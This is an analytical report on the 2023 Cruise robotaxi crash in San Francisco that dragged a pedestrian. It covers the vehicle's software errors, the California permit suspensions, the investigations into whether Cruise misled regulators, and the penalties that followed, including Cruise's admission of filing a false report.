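# Lance Eliot on the Cruise robotaxi pedestrian crash and permit suspension

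## The crash, the suspension and what is known of Eliot's columns

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California suspended the permits that let Cruise run cars without drivers, and a little over a year later GM gave up the robotaxi business. The crash led to arguments over whether the car could have spared the woman some or all of her injuries, and whether Cruise was honest with officials about what had happened. One would expect Lance Eliot, who writes about AI for Forbes and hosts a long-running podcast on self-driving cars, to have commented on both questions, but his comments have so far been hard to find.

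### Eliot's work and the missing columns

Eliot is a consultant and former academic. His author biography in the New Law Journal lists him as Chief AI Scientist at Techbrium, a fellow of CodeX (Stanford Law School's centre for legal informatics) and a former professor at the University of Southern California. According to another biography, in the National Law Review, he has also been a technology executive and venture capitalist, and his Forbes column has had more than 8.1 million views. Author biographies are not neutral, and the view count is for the whole column, which covers much more than cars.

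Eliot's podcast, *Self-Driving Cars* (Eliot, 2018), is narrower. It has passed 100 episodes, and he was still adding to it in August 2026. A typical episode spends six to eighteen minutes on one driving problem, such as U-turns, railroad crossings or snow, and often ends with a pointer to his Forbes column. He usually discusses what he calls "true" self-driving cars, meaning those at Level 4 and Level 5 of the industry's scale. A Level 4 car drives itself without human help under certain conditions, such as within one city, and a Level 5 car does so anywhere. A robotaxi that carries passengers around San Francisco with an empty driver's seat is Level 4.

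The text of Eliot's columns on Cruise, if he wrote any, was not available for this report, and everything attributed to him here comes from the podcast. Searches found no interview, paper or talk in which he discusses Cruise, and no one who cites, quotes or disputes a column of his on the crash. He may have commented on it, but the searches found no dated statement.

None of the podcast episodes listed in Eliot's *Self-Driving Cars* mentions Cruise in its title, and neither do the surviving descriptions of the episodes he released between August 2022 and August 2024. The list includes an episode on the relative risks of self-driving cars, dated 9 October 2023, a week after the crash. An episode about human drivers who bully self-driving cars followed on 20 November, the day after Cruise's chief executive resigned, and one about "edge cases", the rare situations that designers fail to plan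 for, on 16 January 2024.

The episode dates prove little, because Eliot returns to his topics. He covered zipper merging, where two lanes of traffic take turns to become one, in August 2024 and April 2026, and stubborn self-driving cars in October 2024 and June 2026. An episode about risk in October 2023 may have been a response to the news or simply the next item on his list. The titles also don't show everything he covers in nine minutes, so he could have discussed the crash in an episode whose title doesn't mention it. The episode closest to the facts of the crash is *AI Self-Driving Cars That Know When They've Been In A Car Crash*, which makes general remarks on how such a car might detect a collision.

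### Two regulators and a bad August

Like any company that wants to run robotaxis in California, Cruise needed approval from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deploying automated vehicles on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates vehicles for hire, authorises companies to carry passengers.

Cruise had obtained those approvals in stages. According to the news site CalMatters, it gave its first driverless ride in San Francisco in 2020 and opened a driverless service to the public in early 2022, at first only at night. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Cruise and its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

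San Francisco had opposed this. In January the city had written to the CPUC to complain that Cruise cars stopped in traffic lanes and drove into firefighting operations. Michigan Public (2023) reported that, by the time of the vote, city agencies had counted nearly 75 incidents in which self-driving cars obstructed rescue work. Cars had driven through emergency tape, run over fire hoses and blocked firehouse driveways. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told a hearing that month that her crews "cannot be paying attention to an autonomous vehicle" when they have ladders to raise. The tally covers self-driving cars in general, so it does not show how many incidents involved Cruise.

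Seven days after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck and a passenger was hurt. Cruise then halved its San Francisco fleet of 300 vehicles while the DMV investigated. CalMatters reports that the DMV ordered the cut, while Hetzner (2023), in *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco's streets*, reports that the company agreed to it. The difference may be small in practice, since Cruise depended on the DMV for its permits and could not easily refuse. The city attorney, David Chiu, asked the CPUC to put its decision on hold and said he would seek a rehearing. That request was still pending when the October crash happened.

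### The crash of 2 October

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) from an investigation report that Cruise had commissioned. A woman was crossing at Fifth and Market streets against a "Do Not Walk" signal and stopped in traffic. A human driver in the lane next to the Cruise robotaxi hit her and fled. The blow threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which braked hard, hit her and stopped.

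After that stop, the robotaxi began to pull over with the woman underneath it. Designers of automated vehicles plan for a minimal risk condition, a safe stopped state that the vehicle should reach when something goes wrong. Stopping in a live traffic lane often does not qualify, because other cars may hit the stationary one. Cruise had therefore programmed its robotaxis to move out of traffic after a collision, and said in its statement on the crash that the car had attempted "to avoid causing further road safety issues". The software had not recognised that the woman was under the car. The robotaxi dragged her some 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour and, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), also by Koopman, came to rest with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

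No one in the car could have intervened. Cruise had remote assistance staff who could see a vehicle's data and advise or help it, but the car began its pullover without waiting for them.

Within two weeks the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, was looking into Cruise over four incidents, including this one. In a memo of 16 October quoted by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, NHTSA wrote that the company "may not have exercised appropriate caution" around pedestrians in the roadway. The DMV learned of the dragging from NHTSA, a day or more after Cruise had met DMV officials to review the crash. What Cruise showed at that meeting is still in dispute.

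### What California suspended, and on what grounds

Cruise held three permits from the DMV. One allowed it to test cars with a safety driver, a person in the driver's seat who can take over. Another allowed testing with nobody in that seat. The third, a deployment permit, let Cruise put driverless cars into public service. On 24 October the DMV suspended the deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. Cruise kept the permit for testing with a safety driver.

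The CPUC suspended Cruise's authority to carry passengers the same day. Its spokesperson told CalMatters that this was a separate decision. The second suspension was broader than the first in one respect, because it barred Cruise from carrying members of the public even with a safety driver, whether or not they paid. Under the two orders, Cruise could still drive its cars in California with an employee in the driver's seat and no public passengers.

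The DMV set no end date for the suspension. It gave Cruise a list of steps towards reinstatement and said it would not approve reinstatement until the company had met the requirements to the department's satisfaction. Cruise had five days to ask for a hearing about the deployment permit and sixty days for the testing permit.

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four provisions of the state's regulations as reasons for the suspension but describes no facts. Two provisions concern deployment and apply when the DMV determines from the performance of a manufacturer's vehicles that they are not safe for the public's operation, or when the manufacturer has misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. The other two concern testing. One covers any act or omission by the manufacturer, its employees or its contractors that makes the testing an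 unreasonable risk to the public, and the other requires the DMV to suspend a permit immediately when this is necessary for the safety of people on the road.

The DMV set out the facts in the orders it sent to Cruise. KQED obtained one of them and quotes the DMV's charge that Cruise failed to disclose a manoeuvre that "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury to a pedestrian". This charge combines two complaints that the regulations treat separately, that the car dragged a person and that the company, by the DMV's account, did not disclose the dragging. Even if Cruise had persuaded everyone that it hid nothing, the DMV's finding that the vehicles were unsafe would still have been a reason to keep the deployment permit suspended.

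### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

California's orders applied only within the state, where about 150 Cruise robotaxis were operating in San Francisco. Cruise could have kept operating in Phoenix, Austin, Dallas, Houston and Miami, but it chose to stop there too. By the morning of 27 October, Fortune (2023) was reporting that the company had grounded its entire fleet. Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust* (2023) puts that fleet at 950 cars. On those figures, the state's orders took roughly a sixth of Cruise's cars off the road.

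On 8 November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because of the crash, updating their software over the air. Kyle Vogt, its co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 19 November, and GM replaced him with two co-presidents, Cruise's head of engineering and GM's general counsel. Other executives left after him, and Cruise cut 24 per cent of its workforce, about 900 jobs.

Cruise began returning cars to public roads in May 2024, but on 10 December GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. S&P Global quotes a call with investors that day in which GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, cited the time and money needed to build up a robotaxi service, as well as growing competition. Tech.co's *General Motors has Called Time on Cruise Self-Driving Robotaxis* reports that GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year. GM planned to use Cruise's technology for driver assistance in privately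 owned cars instead, which Fortune (2024) likened to Tesla's practice of selling limited self-driving features as an add-on.

These reasons are commercial and do not include the crash, though it is hard to believe the crash played no part. Cruise kept its cars off the road for half a year while a competitor carried on, which added to the time and money it still needed. GM's public statements do not show how much weight it gave to that, so they are not enough to support the claim that "the crash killed Cruise". GM has not ruled out a return either. About eighteen months after the closure, The Next Web's *GM says its autonomous cars will eventually be capable of running as robotaxis too* reported that the company's chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, expected its personal vehicles to eventually be capable of running as robotaxis.

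### Who else took a position

The DMV holds that Cruise's vehicles were unsafe and that the company withheld information about the dragging from the agency. Cruise called the crash an "extremely rare event" and insisted that it had shown DMV officials the complete video the next day. In January 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to investigate its dealings with regulators and the media, reported to the boards of Cruise and GM that the suspension resulted largely from poor leadership at Cruise. Dan Luu, a software engineer, has published detailed notes on the report. The engineering firm Exponent studied the technical causes of the crash, and Cruise published a partly redacted version of Exponent's analysis alongside the lawyers' report. Koopman, using the same published record, argues that the robotaxi had several ways to avoid hitting the woman and that more cautious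 operation would have prevented the dragging.

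## Whether the robotaxi could have avoided the injuries

The robotaxi hit the woman and ran over her, then dragged her. Cruise has a reasonable defence for the collision but almost none for the dragging. The engineering evidence on both comes from the Exponent analysis, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC together with the Quinn Emanuel report. Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light, so their findings against the company are hard to dismiss.

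### Ten seconds at Fifth and Market

Shortly before 9:30 p.m. the robotaxi was waiting at a red light, with the hit-and-run driver's Nissan in the lane to its left. The light turned green ten seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, and both cars set off across the intersection. About two seconds later she stepped into the crosswalk on the far side.

The pedestrian took 2.6 seconds to cross the robotaxi's lane. By Koopman's reading of the speed graphs, the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour in that time, because its software predicted that she would be out of its lane when it arrived. The prediction was correct, but she stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

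The software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it projected for them were consistent with a collision. But it used those paths only to check whether either would get in the robotaxi's way. According to Exponent, it did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit the woman.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 miles an hour without braking. It carried her for 1.7 seconds, on its hood and then its roof, while it swerved left over the centre line and back to the right. She came off and landed face down about 21.5 feet in front of the robotaxi, which was travelling at 18.4 miles an hour and still speeding up slightly. The software sent its first braking command about half a second after she landed. A quarter of a second later, the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, after braking had slowed it by half a mile an hour.

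### Cruise's defence

Cruise's case starts with the Nissan driver's responsibility for the crash. The Quinn Emanuel report states that it "would never have occurred but for a human hit-and-run driver", and the police found that driver "most at fault". The robotaxi had a green light and was below the 25-mile-an-hour limit. Few drivers watch for a person coming over the roof of the car next to them, and Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical".

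Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. It cites research that puts drivers' response time at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for a hazard they expect and 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. The woman was in the robotaxi's lane for 0.78 seconds before it reached her.

Exponent wrote that a collision "may not have been avoidable", but it also listed the robotaxi's failure to anticipate that the woman might enter its lane as a contributing factor.

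Exponent's calculations also make the collision look more avoidable than its summary does. Exponent calculated that, allowing for the delay in the brakes, the last moment a braking command could have prevented any contact was 0.78 seconds before contact, which is when the pedestrian landed. Software that responded only to her landing would have had to react instantly, which no real system can do. But the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before contact, so a robotaxi programmed to brake in response to that impact would have had about 2.1 seconds to start braking. This is hard to reconcile with the summary's statement that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact.

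The same calculation weakens the comparison with human drivers. A driver who saw the Nissan hit the woman and took 2 seconds to respond would have braked 0.9 seconds before contact, just early enough to stop. One who took 3 seconds would have hit her before braking. Exponent is therefore right for most of its range of response times, but the quickest drivers in that range could have stopped.

Koopman also objects to the standard used to judge the robotaxi. Companies promote automated vehicles as having better sensors and faster reactions than people. He complains that Exponent switches between standards, treating the robotaxi as a highly capable machine at one point and excusing it at another because a person would have been too slow.

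### The chances Koopman thinks it missed

The earliest missed chance Koopman describes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* came while the woman was crossing the robotaxi's lane. California's vehicle code requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take any other action needed to protect the pedestrian, but the robotaxi accelerated. If it had slowed, it would have had more time to react when she ended up back in its lane.

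Given the wording of the law, Cruise could argue that the pedestrian's safety required nothing more, since she was on course to clear the lane and did clear it. Koopman writes in one place that the robotaxi "potentially violated" the law, but in another he states without qualification that accelerating into a pedestrian in a crosswalk is inconsistent with it.

His argument about the next few seconds is better. The woman was standing in live traffic with a car coming at her, and someone in that position may act unpredictably. Koopman suggests that if she had noticed the Nissan, she might have run back towards the kerb and into the robotaxi's path. This answers the "insane hypothetical" remark, because it doesn't require a pedestrian to fly over a car. A robotaxi that slowed for a pedestrian stranded in the next lane would have been better prepared for either event.

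The woman was moving at 2.6 miles an hour when the Nissan hit her, but the published analysis redacts her direction. Koopman thinks she may have been heading back the way she came. If so, she was already walking towards the robotaxi's lane, which would greatly weaken Cruise's claim that she was well out of the robotaxi's way.

Automated cars sometimes brake for hazards that are not there, and more cautious software would do so more often. Engineers call this phantom braking. It annoys passengers and raises the risk of a rear-end collision. Koopman accepts that there is a trade-off between these false alarms and quick reactions to real obstacles. That trade-off is a serious objection to braking hard for every pedestrian in the next lane, but a much weaker one to holding a steady speed, or easing off a little, when someone is stuck in traffic a few feet away.

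Exponent notes that a braking command at any point in the half-second after the woman landed could have made the impact less severe, though it did not estimate by how much. On this evidence, a more defensive robotaxi would probably have hit her more slowly or missed her, but many careful human drivers would have hit her too. The collision alone is therefore weak evidence that the robotaxi drove worse than a person.

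### How a stop turned into a pullover

The robotaxi's left front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second.

Cruise's software based its response to a collision partly on what the car had hit and partly on where on the car the impact occurred. It classed anything other than a vehicle or similarly large object as a "vulnerable road user", meaning a person outside a vehicle. The software had lost track of the woman by this time and registered only "occupied space" ahead, but under this rule it still treated her as a person. Exponent therefore concludes that the patchy recognition did not affect how the software responded.

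The system's decisive error was to record a side impact when the woman was in front of the car. It worked out where the impact had come from using its tracking data from just before contact, when most of her was out of view of the lidars, the sensors that measure distance with laser light. They could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane.

The software misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, so the robotaxi began a pullover manoeuvre, which Exponent calls an "outermost lane stop", instead of making an emergency stop. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and should have stayed where it was, but its digital map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so it drove on to find another spot. If the software had identified either the impact or the lane edge correctly, the robotaxi would probably have stayed put.

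Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, which means that the car behaved as its engineers had built it to. Koopman calls this kind of problem a functional insufficiency, meaning that every part works but the design cannot cope with the situation. A design problem is not limited to one car, as a broken sensor would have been, and Cruise recalled 950 cars.

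The robotaxi also had evidence that something was wrong while it was moving. Its left side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Her body also held the car back and made a wheel slip, which eventually triggered a fault mode that stopped the car. The software did not connect the slipping with a trapped person. The Quinn Emanuel report estimates that without the fault mode, the pullover might have continued for up to 100 feet.

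### Stay put or move 20 feet

Koopman's argument about the dragging depends on the choice at the stop. These are the main events in Exponent's and Koopman's timelines.

| Seconds after the robotaxi touched the woman | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control responds to a slipping wheel |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance staff in Arizona connect to its video and audio |
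| 5.8 | The fault mode starts to bring it to a halt |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian 20 feet in about seven seconds, an average of about 2 miles an hour. Exponent gives a top speed of 7.7 miles an hour, so the robotaxi must have moved much more slowly than that for most of the time.

The remote staff had less than seven seconds to act. If they connected at the five-second mark, they had 3.8 seconds before the car came to rest, and only 0.8 seconds before the fault mode began to stop it anyway. Exponent allows 1.1 seconds for a quick driver who already expects a hazard to react. The staff's video and audio also apparently lagged slightly. It was not their job to take control of the car. They had no remote steering wheel, and they stepped in only when a car's software asked for help. Koopman writes that the robotaxi sent such a request after the crash but moved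 off without waiting for an answer.

If the robotaxi had waited, the staff would have connected about three seconds after the stop, with the car stationary and no deadline. Waiting would have blocked a lane and created some risk that another car would run into the back of the robotaxi. San Francisco had been complaining about blocked lanes for months, and Koopman suspects that this pressure is why Cruise programmed such a quick pullover. But pulling over had almost no benefit here, because the robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, on a street that was about to fill with emergency vehicles. There was also a chance that whatever it had just hit was underneath it, and the software was already treating the object as a person. Even if that chance was small, it justified waiting a few seconds to check.

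Koopman's claim that waiting would have prevented the dragging assumes that the remote staff would have made the right decision, and there is some reason to doubt that. A Cruise employee's interview notes record that one operator saw the woman "flung onto hood" and could hear bumps, yet the company first graded the crash as minor based on what remote assistance had reported. The reason for that grade is unclear because Quinn Emanuel did not manage to interview the operators. Still, the operators only had to avoid ordering the car forward, and emergency crews arrived within eight minutes and asked them to keep it still.

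Koopman's other remedy is a safety driver. Exponent writes that an alert driver would have been aware of an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". It qualifies its conclusion about the collision by citing glare, darkness and reaction times, but it does not qualify this one. Cruise defends the first impact by pointing to what a human driver would have done, so it has to accept the same test for the second movement, which the robotaxi failed.

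Avoiding the dragging would not have prevented all of the woman's injuries. By the time the robotaxi first stopped, two cars had hit her and one had run over her. Neither Exponent nor Koopman separates the injuries caused by those events from those caused by the dragging, although Koopman has no doubt that the dragging made her injuries much worse.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium has since released a best practice on how automated vehicles should react and communicate after a collision. An engineer from the group discusses the new guidance in SAE's podcast episode *What Happens After a Crash?* (2025).

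### Eliot on detecting a crash

Eliot's podcast covers an earlier step, how a self-driving car can tell that it has been in a crash. He names no company in the passages quoted here, so none of them judges Cruise specifically. In his episode on edge cases, Eliot (2024) explains how they are "befuddling" progress on self-driving cars. Cruise's chief executive had called the crash an "edge case", but the term is too common in the field to connect the episode to the crash.

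Eliot released an episode on crash awareness in June 2024. Another, *AI Self-Driving Cars That Know When They've Been In A Car Crash*, has an audio file dated March 2026 and nearly the same title, so it may be a reissue. In the later one, Eliot counts everything from a head-on collision to a minor fender bender as a crash. He warns that another car could sideswipe a self-driving car and "the AI today might be oblivious". The self-driving car might also hit a small animal head-on without detecting it. He attributes this to blind spots, which depend on the car's sensors and on how its developers built the AI.

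The Cruise robotaxi detected the collision as soon as its bumper touched the woman, so it was not oblivious in this sense. But it misjudged where the impact occurred and what to do next. Eliot's point about blind spots does apply, because the lidars had a poor view of the area just in front of the car, where she was.

The detection methods Eliot lists would have added little. He calls airbag deployment the "obvious" one, but it was unlikely to be much use here, because a person is too light to slow a car much and Exponent found no visible structural damage on the robotaxi. Eliot also expects the AI to calculate the chances of a crash from cameras, radar, lidar, ultrasonic sensors and thermal imaging. The robotaxi's software did predict an imminent collision, 0.41 seconds beforehand. A thermal sensor aimed under the car might have detected the pedestrian there after the collision, but Koopman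 argues that the robotaxi did not need another sensor, because the side camera already had the pedestrian's legs in view.

Microphones are more promising. Eliot expects self-driving cars to have them inside for talking with passengers, and sound could have been useful in this crash if the operator's account of audible bumps is right. A summary on the episode's page, which is not in Eliot's words, also mentions passengers who alert the AI and drones that inspect the car for damage. The robotaxi had no passengers that night, and a drone would have helped only if the car had stayed where it was.

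## Whether Cruise misled regulators, and what oversight should require

Cruise met officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol at 11:30 a.m. on 3 October, about fourteen hours after the crash. In its suspension order, the DMV alleges that the footage Cruise showed at the meeting ended with the robotaxi's first stop, and that Cruise did not disclose that the vehicle then moved again. The department learned of this pullover manoeuvre from another agency. On the day of the suspension, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told the DMV's director "we did show you the Full Video". He meant a 45-second recording from nine of the robotaxi's cameras, one of which captured the dragging.

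Both accounts can be true if Cruise played the full video but the DMV didn't see the end of it. The evidence suggests this happened, but it doesn't explain why nobody at the meeting told the DMV about the dragging.

### What the DMV saw

Most of the evidence comes from the Quinn Emanuel report. Cruise and GM were the firm's clients. Its lawyers interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, so their account of the DMV's side is second-hand. They also collected more than 205,000 documents, and the messages they quote from October 2023 are better evidence than what people remembered weeks or months later.

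The witnesses do not fully agree on whether the DMV saw the full video. The lawyers write in one passage that all but one of Cruise's participants said it did, and in another that some could not recall which version was played. The one who disagreed shared the DMV's recollection. Cruise's security analysts examined the computer of the engineer who had played the video, but it held several versions and they could not establish which one he had used.

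Some of the DMV's remarks support Cruise. On 10 October the department asked for a longer recording with "the nine camera views". Three days later Cruise showed it a six-camera version. According to Cruise employees, a DMV official objected that this was not the video the department had seen before, and asked where the nine-camera view was. Cruise staff had also cut 4-second and 12-second clips with regulators in mind, but each showed only one angle. An official who remembered nine cameras had probably seen at least part of the full video.

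There is less reason to think the DMV saw the last part. At the NHTSA meeting an hour earlier, the engineer's connection was so poor that the video kept freezing or going blank. He also paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. After the DMV meeting he apologised to a colleague for "the bandwidth issues". Quinn Emanuel concluded that connection faults probably spoiled the video in that day's meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV.

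At 3:30 p.m., Cruise showed the video to officials from San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department, and it finally played without trouble. The officials had Cruise replay it up to half a dozen times and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. A Cruise employee who was also seeing the video for the first time compared the car's second movement to a "jolt of lightning".

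Cruise most likely played the full video, and the DMV missed its end. One Cruise witness suggested that the state officials were too shocked to look at the screen, which may be true of some of them. By a Cruise executive's account, the mayor's transport adviser noticed the car move again but asked nothing about the dragging. Still, it is hard to believe that a larger group of state officials saw the same thing that morning and asked nothing.

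Quinn Emanuel is right to call the debate over the video "really beside the point", because Cruise's staff accept that they never told the DMV in words about the dragging. As two of them remember it, the closest they came was the engineer's remark that the car had gone to a minimal risk condition. A regulator might infer from this that the car had tried to pull over, but not that a person was under it.

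### What Cruise knew, and what it told reporters

The engineer who played the video had worked out that the car moved again with the pedestrian underneath, and at 3:45 a.m. he posted this in an internal channel with 77 employees. Managers discussed the dragging at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45. More than 100 employees, including some who would brief officials, knew of it before the briefings began.

Cruise planned to let the "video speak for itself" and answer any questions, as it had done after earlier incidents. According to notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting, the deputy general counsel thought the dragging was the "biggest issue candidly" and that Cruise would need to explain it. She also attended the DMV meeting, but its talking points left out the dragging. The plan could work only if the regulators saw the video clearly and asked the right question, and nobody changed the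 plan when the video failed.

Cruise treated reporters worse than it treated regulators. Shortly after midnight, its communications staff drafted a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They did not yet know about the pullover. By morning they knew, but senior leaders decided not to change the company's public account. Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line into the afternoon, along with a video that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman.

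The head of communications argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". That may justify declining an interview, but it doesn't excuse repeating a statement that Cruise knew was misleading. On 5 October a Forbes news reporter, who had heard from a San Francisco politician that the car had dragged the woman, asked Cruise whether this was true. Cruise chose not to answer, and the article published the next day appears to have been the first public report of the dragging.

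### The finding on intent

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. Its main argument was that hiding the dragging from the DMV would have made no sense, because Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. on 3 October and showed it to the city two hours later, and agencies talk to each other.

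This is a good argument that Cruise had no plan to hide the dragging from every regulator. It is much weaker against a simpler possibility, that Cruise's staff meant to show the whole video, realised that the DMV had missed the worst part, and said nothing. There is some evidence for this, though it is hearsay. Two interviewees had heard that a participant was relieved after the meeting, and one recalled the words "we dodged a bullet". The lawyers answer that relief "does not establish intent to deceive in the first instance", which leaves open what Cruise intended after the meeting.

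Cruise had several chances to correct the omission. At noon that day its engineers showed senior managers a chart of the car's second movement, but nobody called the DMV. When the DMV asked for video a week later, Cruise's staff debated the legal risks and held it back for three days. The six-camera version they then screened lacked the low front views that showed the pullover most clearly. Cruise uploaded the full video the same day, after the DMV insisted. None of this proves that Cruise decided to deceive the DMV. But the DMV was right that Cruise had left it with a false picture of the crash, and Cruise was at fault for that whether or not anyone intended it.

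### What Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors

Cruise also had to report the crash to NHTSA in writing. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which the agency signed in September 2024, explains that companies must report certain crashes within a day and update the report on the tenth day, and that the form asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the dragging out of both reports. It first described it in an update on 3 November, ten days after the suspension and, according to Quinn Emanuel, at GM's urging.

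A paralegal wrote the first report and said he had not known about the dragging. But his draft went for approval to the deputy general counsel, who had discussed the dragging that morning. The draft described the Nissan as "launching" the pedestrian in front of the robotaxi, and this was changed to "deflecting" in the final version, so someone was paying attention to the wording. Some employees thought the form covered only the collision itself, but that is hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash". The paralegal filed the second report, which stated that there were no updates, apparently without any lawyer reviewing it.

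Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. NHTSA "asserted" in the order that Cruise knew of the dragging when it filed the two reports, but made no finding about intent. Cruise also added missing details to its reports on four other crashes, all at low speed and without severe injuries. For at least two years, it had to report to NHTSA every 90 days on its operations, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures. The first report on operations was due 60 days after the order took effect, in late November at the earliest. GM gave up on robotaxis about two weeks later, soon after NHTSA had gained this closer oversight.

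The criminal case went further. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The company agreed to a $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company meets certain terms. The terms ran for three years and included a safety compliance programme and annual reports to the prosecutors. The company promised to comply and said it was "under new leadership", in a statement quoted by Transport Topics in *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024).

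If its lawyers' finding is read broadly, Cruise admitted what they had said nobody could establish. But when Cruise published the lawyers' report, it described the finding as being about the oral briefings on 3 October, and the admission does not contradict that narrower version. Prosecutors accept that Cruise's staff tried to show NHTSA the video and that technical problems cut off the dragging. They base the charge on Cruise's own written report.

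But Quinn Emanuel concluded more broadly that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leadership or employees had sought to mislead regulators or hide the details of the crash from them. It attributed the gaps in the written reports to Cruise misreading the rules and leaving too much to a paralegal. That is hard to reconcile with Cruise's admission ten months later that it filed a false record to influence an investigation. The lawyers had warned, however, that their findings could change as they reviewed more documents.

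The admission calls for caution because a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, and this one covers an intent to "influence" as well as to obstruct. Cruise also sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before it filed the false report, which is hard to reconcile with an intent to deceive the agency. Even so, Cruise's formal admission of intent is stronger evidence than a finding by lawyers it had hired that the evidence fell short. The admission concerns NHTSA, however, and does not settle what Cruise intended at the DMV meeting.

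### The CPUC's fine

Cruise told the CPUC even less at first. A Cruise employee phoned a CPUC analyst on 3 October and did not mention the pullover. The employee says he offered to show the analyst the video and she declined, but she stated in a sworn declaration that he made no such offer. Quinn Emanuel found internal messages that support his account, including one from 10 October, well before the CPUC brought its case.

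The CPUC asked for information on 5 October and gave Cruise 14 days to reply. Cruise replied on the last day with the full video and a written account that mentioned the pullover but not the dragging. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), issued on 1 December, ordered Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions for giving incomplete information and misleading the public. It accused the company of withholding information for 15 days.

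Cruise could fairly complain that the CPUC itself set the deadline that accounts for most of those days. The charge makes sense only if a company must volunteer the worst facts about a crash. The CPUC evidently thought so, and Quinn Emanuel, on Cruise's side, agreed that regulators should get all material facts whether or not they ask.

Cruise first offered $75,000, or $5,000 a day. Judge Robert Mason was unimpressed and, Local News Matters reports, compared the company to Eddie Haskell, a television comedy character who smiles and tells half the truth. Cruise raised its offer to $7,500 a day, or $112,500 in total, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum penalty. The commission approved the settlement on 20 June 2024 (Chiem, 2024, *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*). It rejected calls for an independent investigation (SFist, 2024, *Cruise Fined $112,500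 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation*).

The three penalties total about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that SFist reported Cruise paid the pedestrian. They were trivial next to GM's spending on the robotaxi business. Only the permit suspension seriously threatened Cruise, so what the DMV can find out, and how quickly, matters a great deal.

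### Crash reporting before and after 2026

In October 2023 the DMV could find out little without Cruise's help. The old section 227.48 of the *California Code of Regulations* required a company testing automated vehicles to send the DMV a report within ten days of any collision that caused damage, injury or death. The rule named only the two kinds of testing permit. The robotaxi that dragged the woman was operating under a deployment permit, so Cruise concluded it did not have to file this report. It sent the DMV a form with insurance details and no description of the crash.

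The state therefore asked for less information about robotaxis in public service than about test cars with a safety driver. Because Cruise didn't have to file a written account, the DMV had to rely on a video call. The CPUC settlement addressed this gap only for Cruise, by requiring it to file collision reports modelled on the DMV's, according to The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*.

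The police were in a similar position on the night of the crash. Instead of impounding the robotaxi, which held the only complete recording, they let Cruise take it away in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video that did not include the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel's recommendations are mostly about the company's own conduct. The firm recommended a small team for dealing with regulators that would answer directly to the chief executive, a smaller crisis team with someone clearly in charge, and prompt corrections to reports as new facts came in. It also recommended that a senior engineer or chief safety officer approve every crash report together with a regulatory lawyer. Cruise accepted all of these. Joint approval would probably have caught the omission of the dragging from the first NHTSA report, but only if the people approving it wanted the dragging included, which a regulator cannot count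 on.

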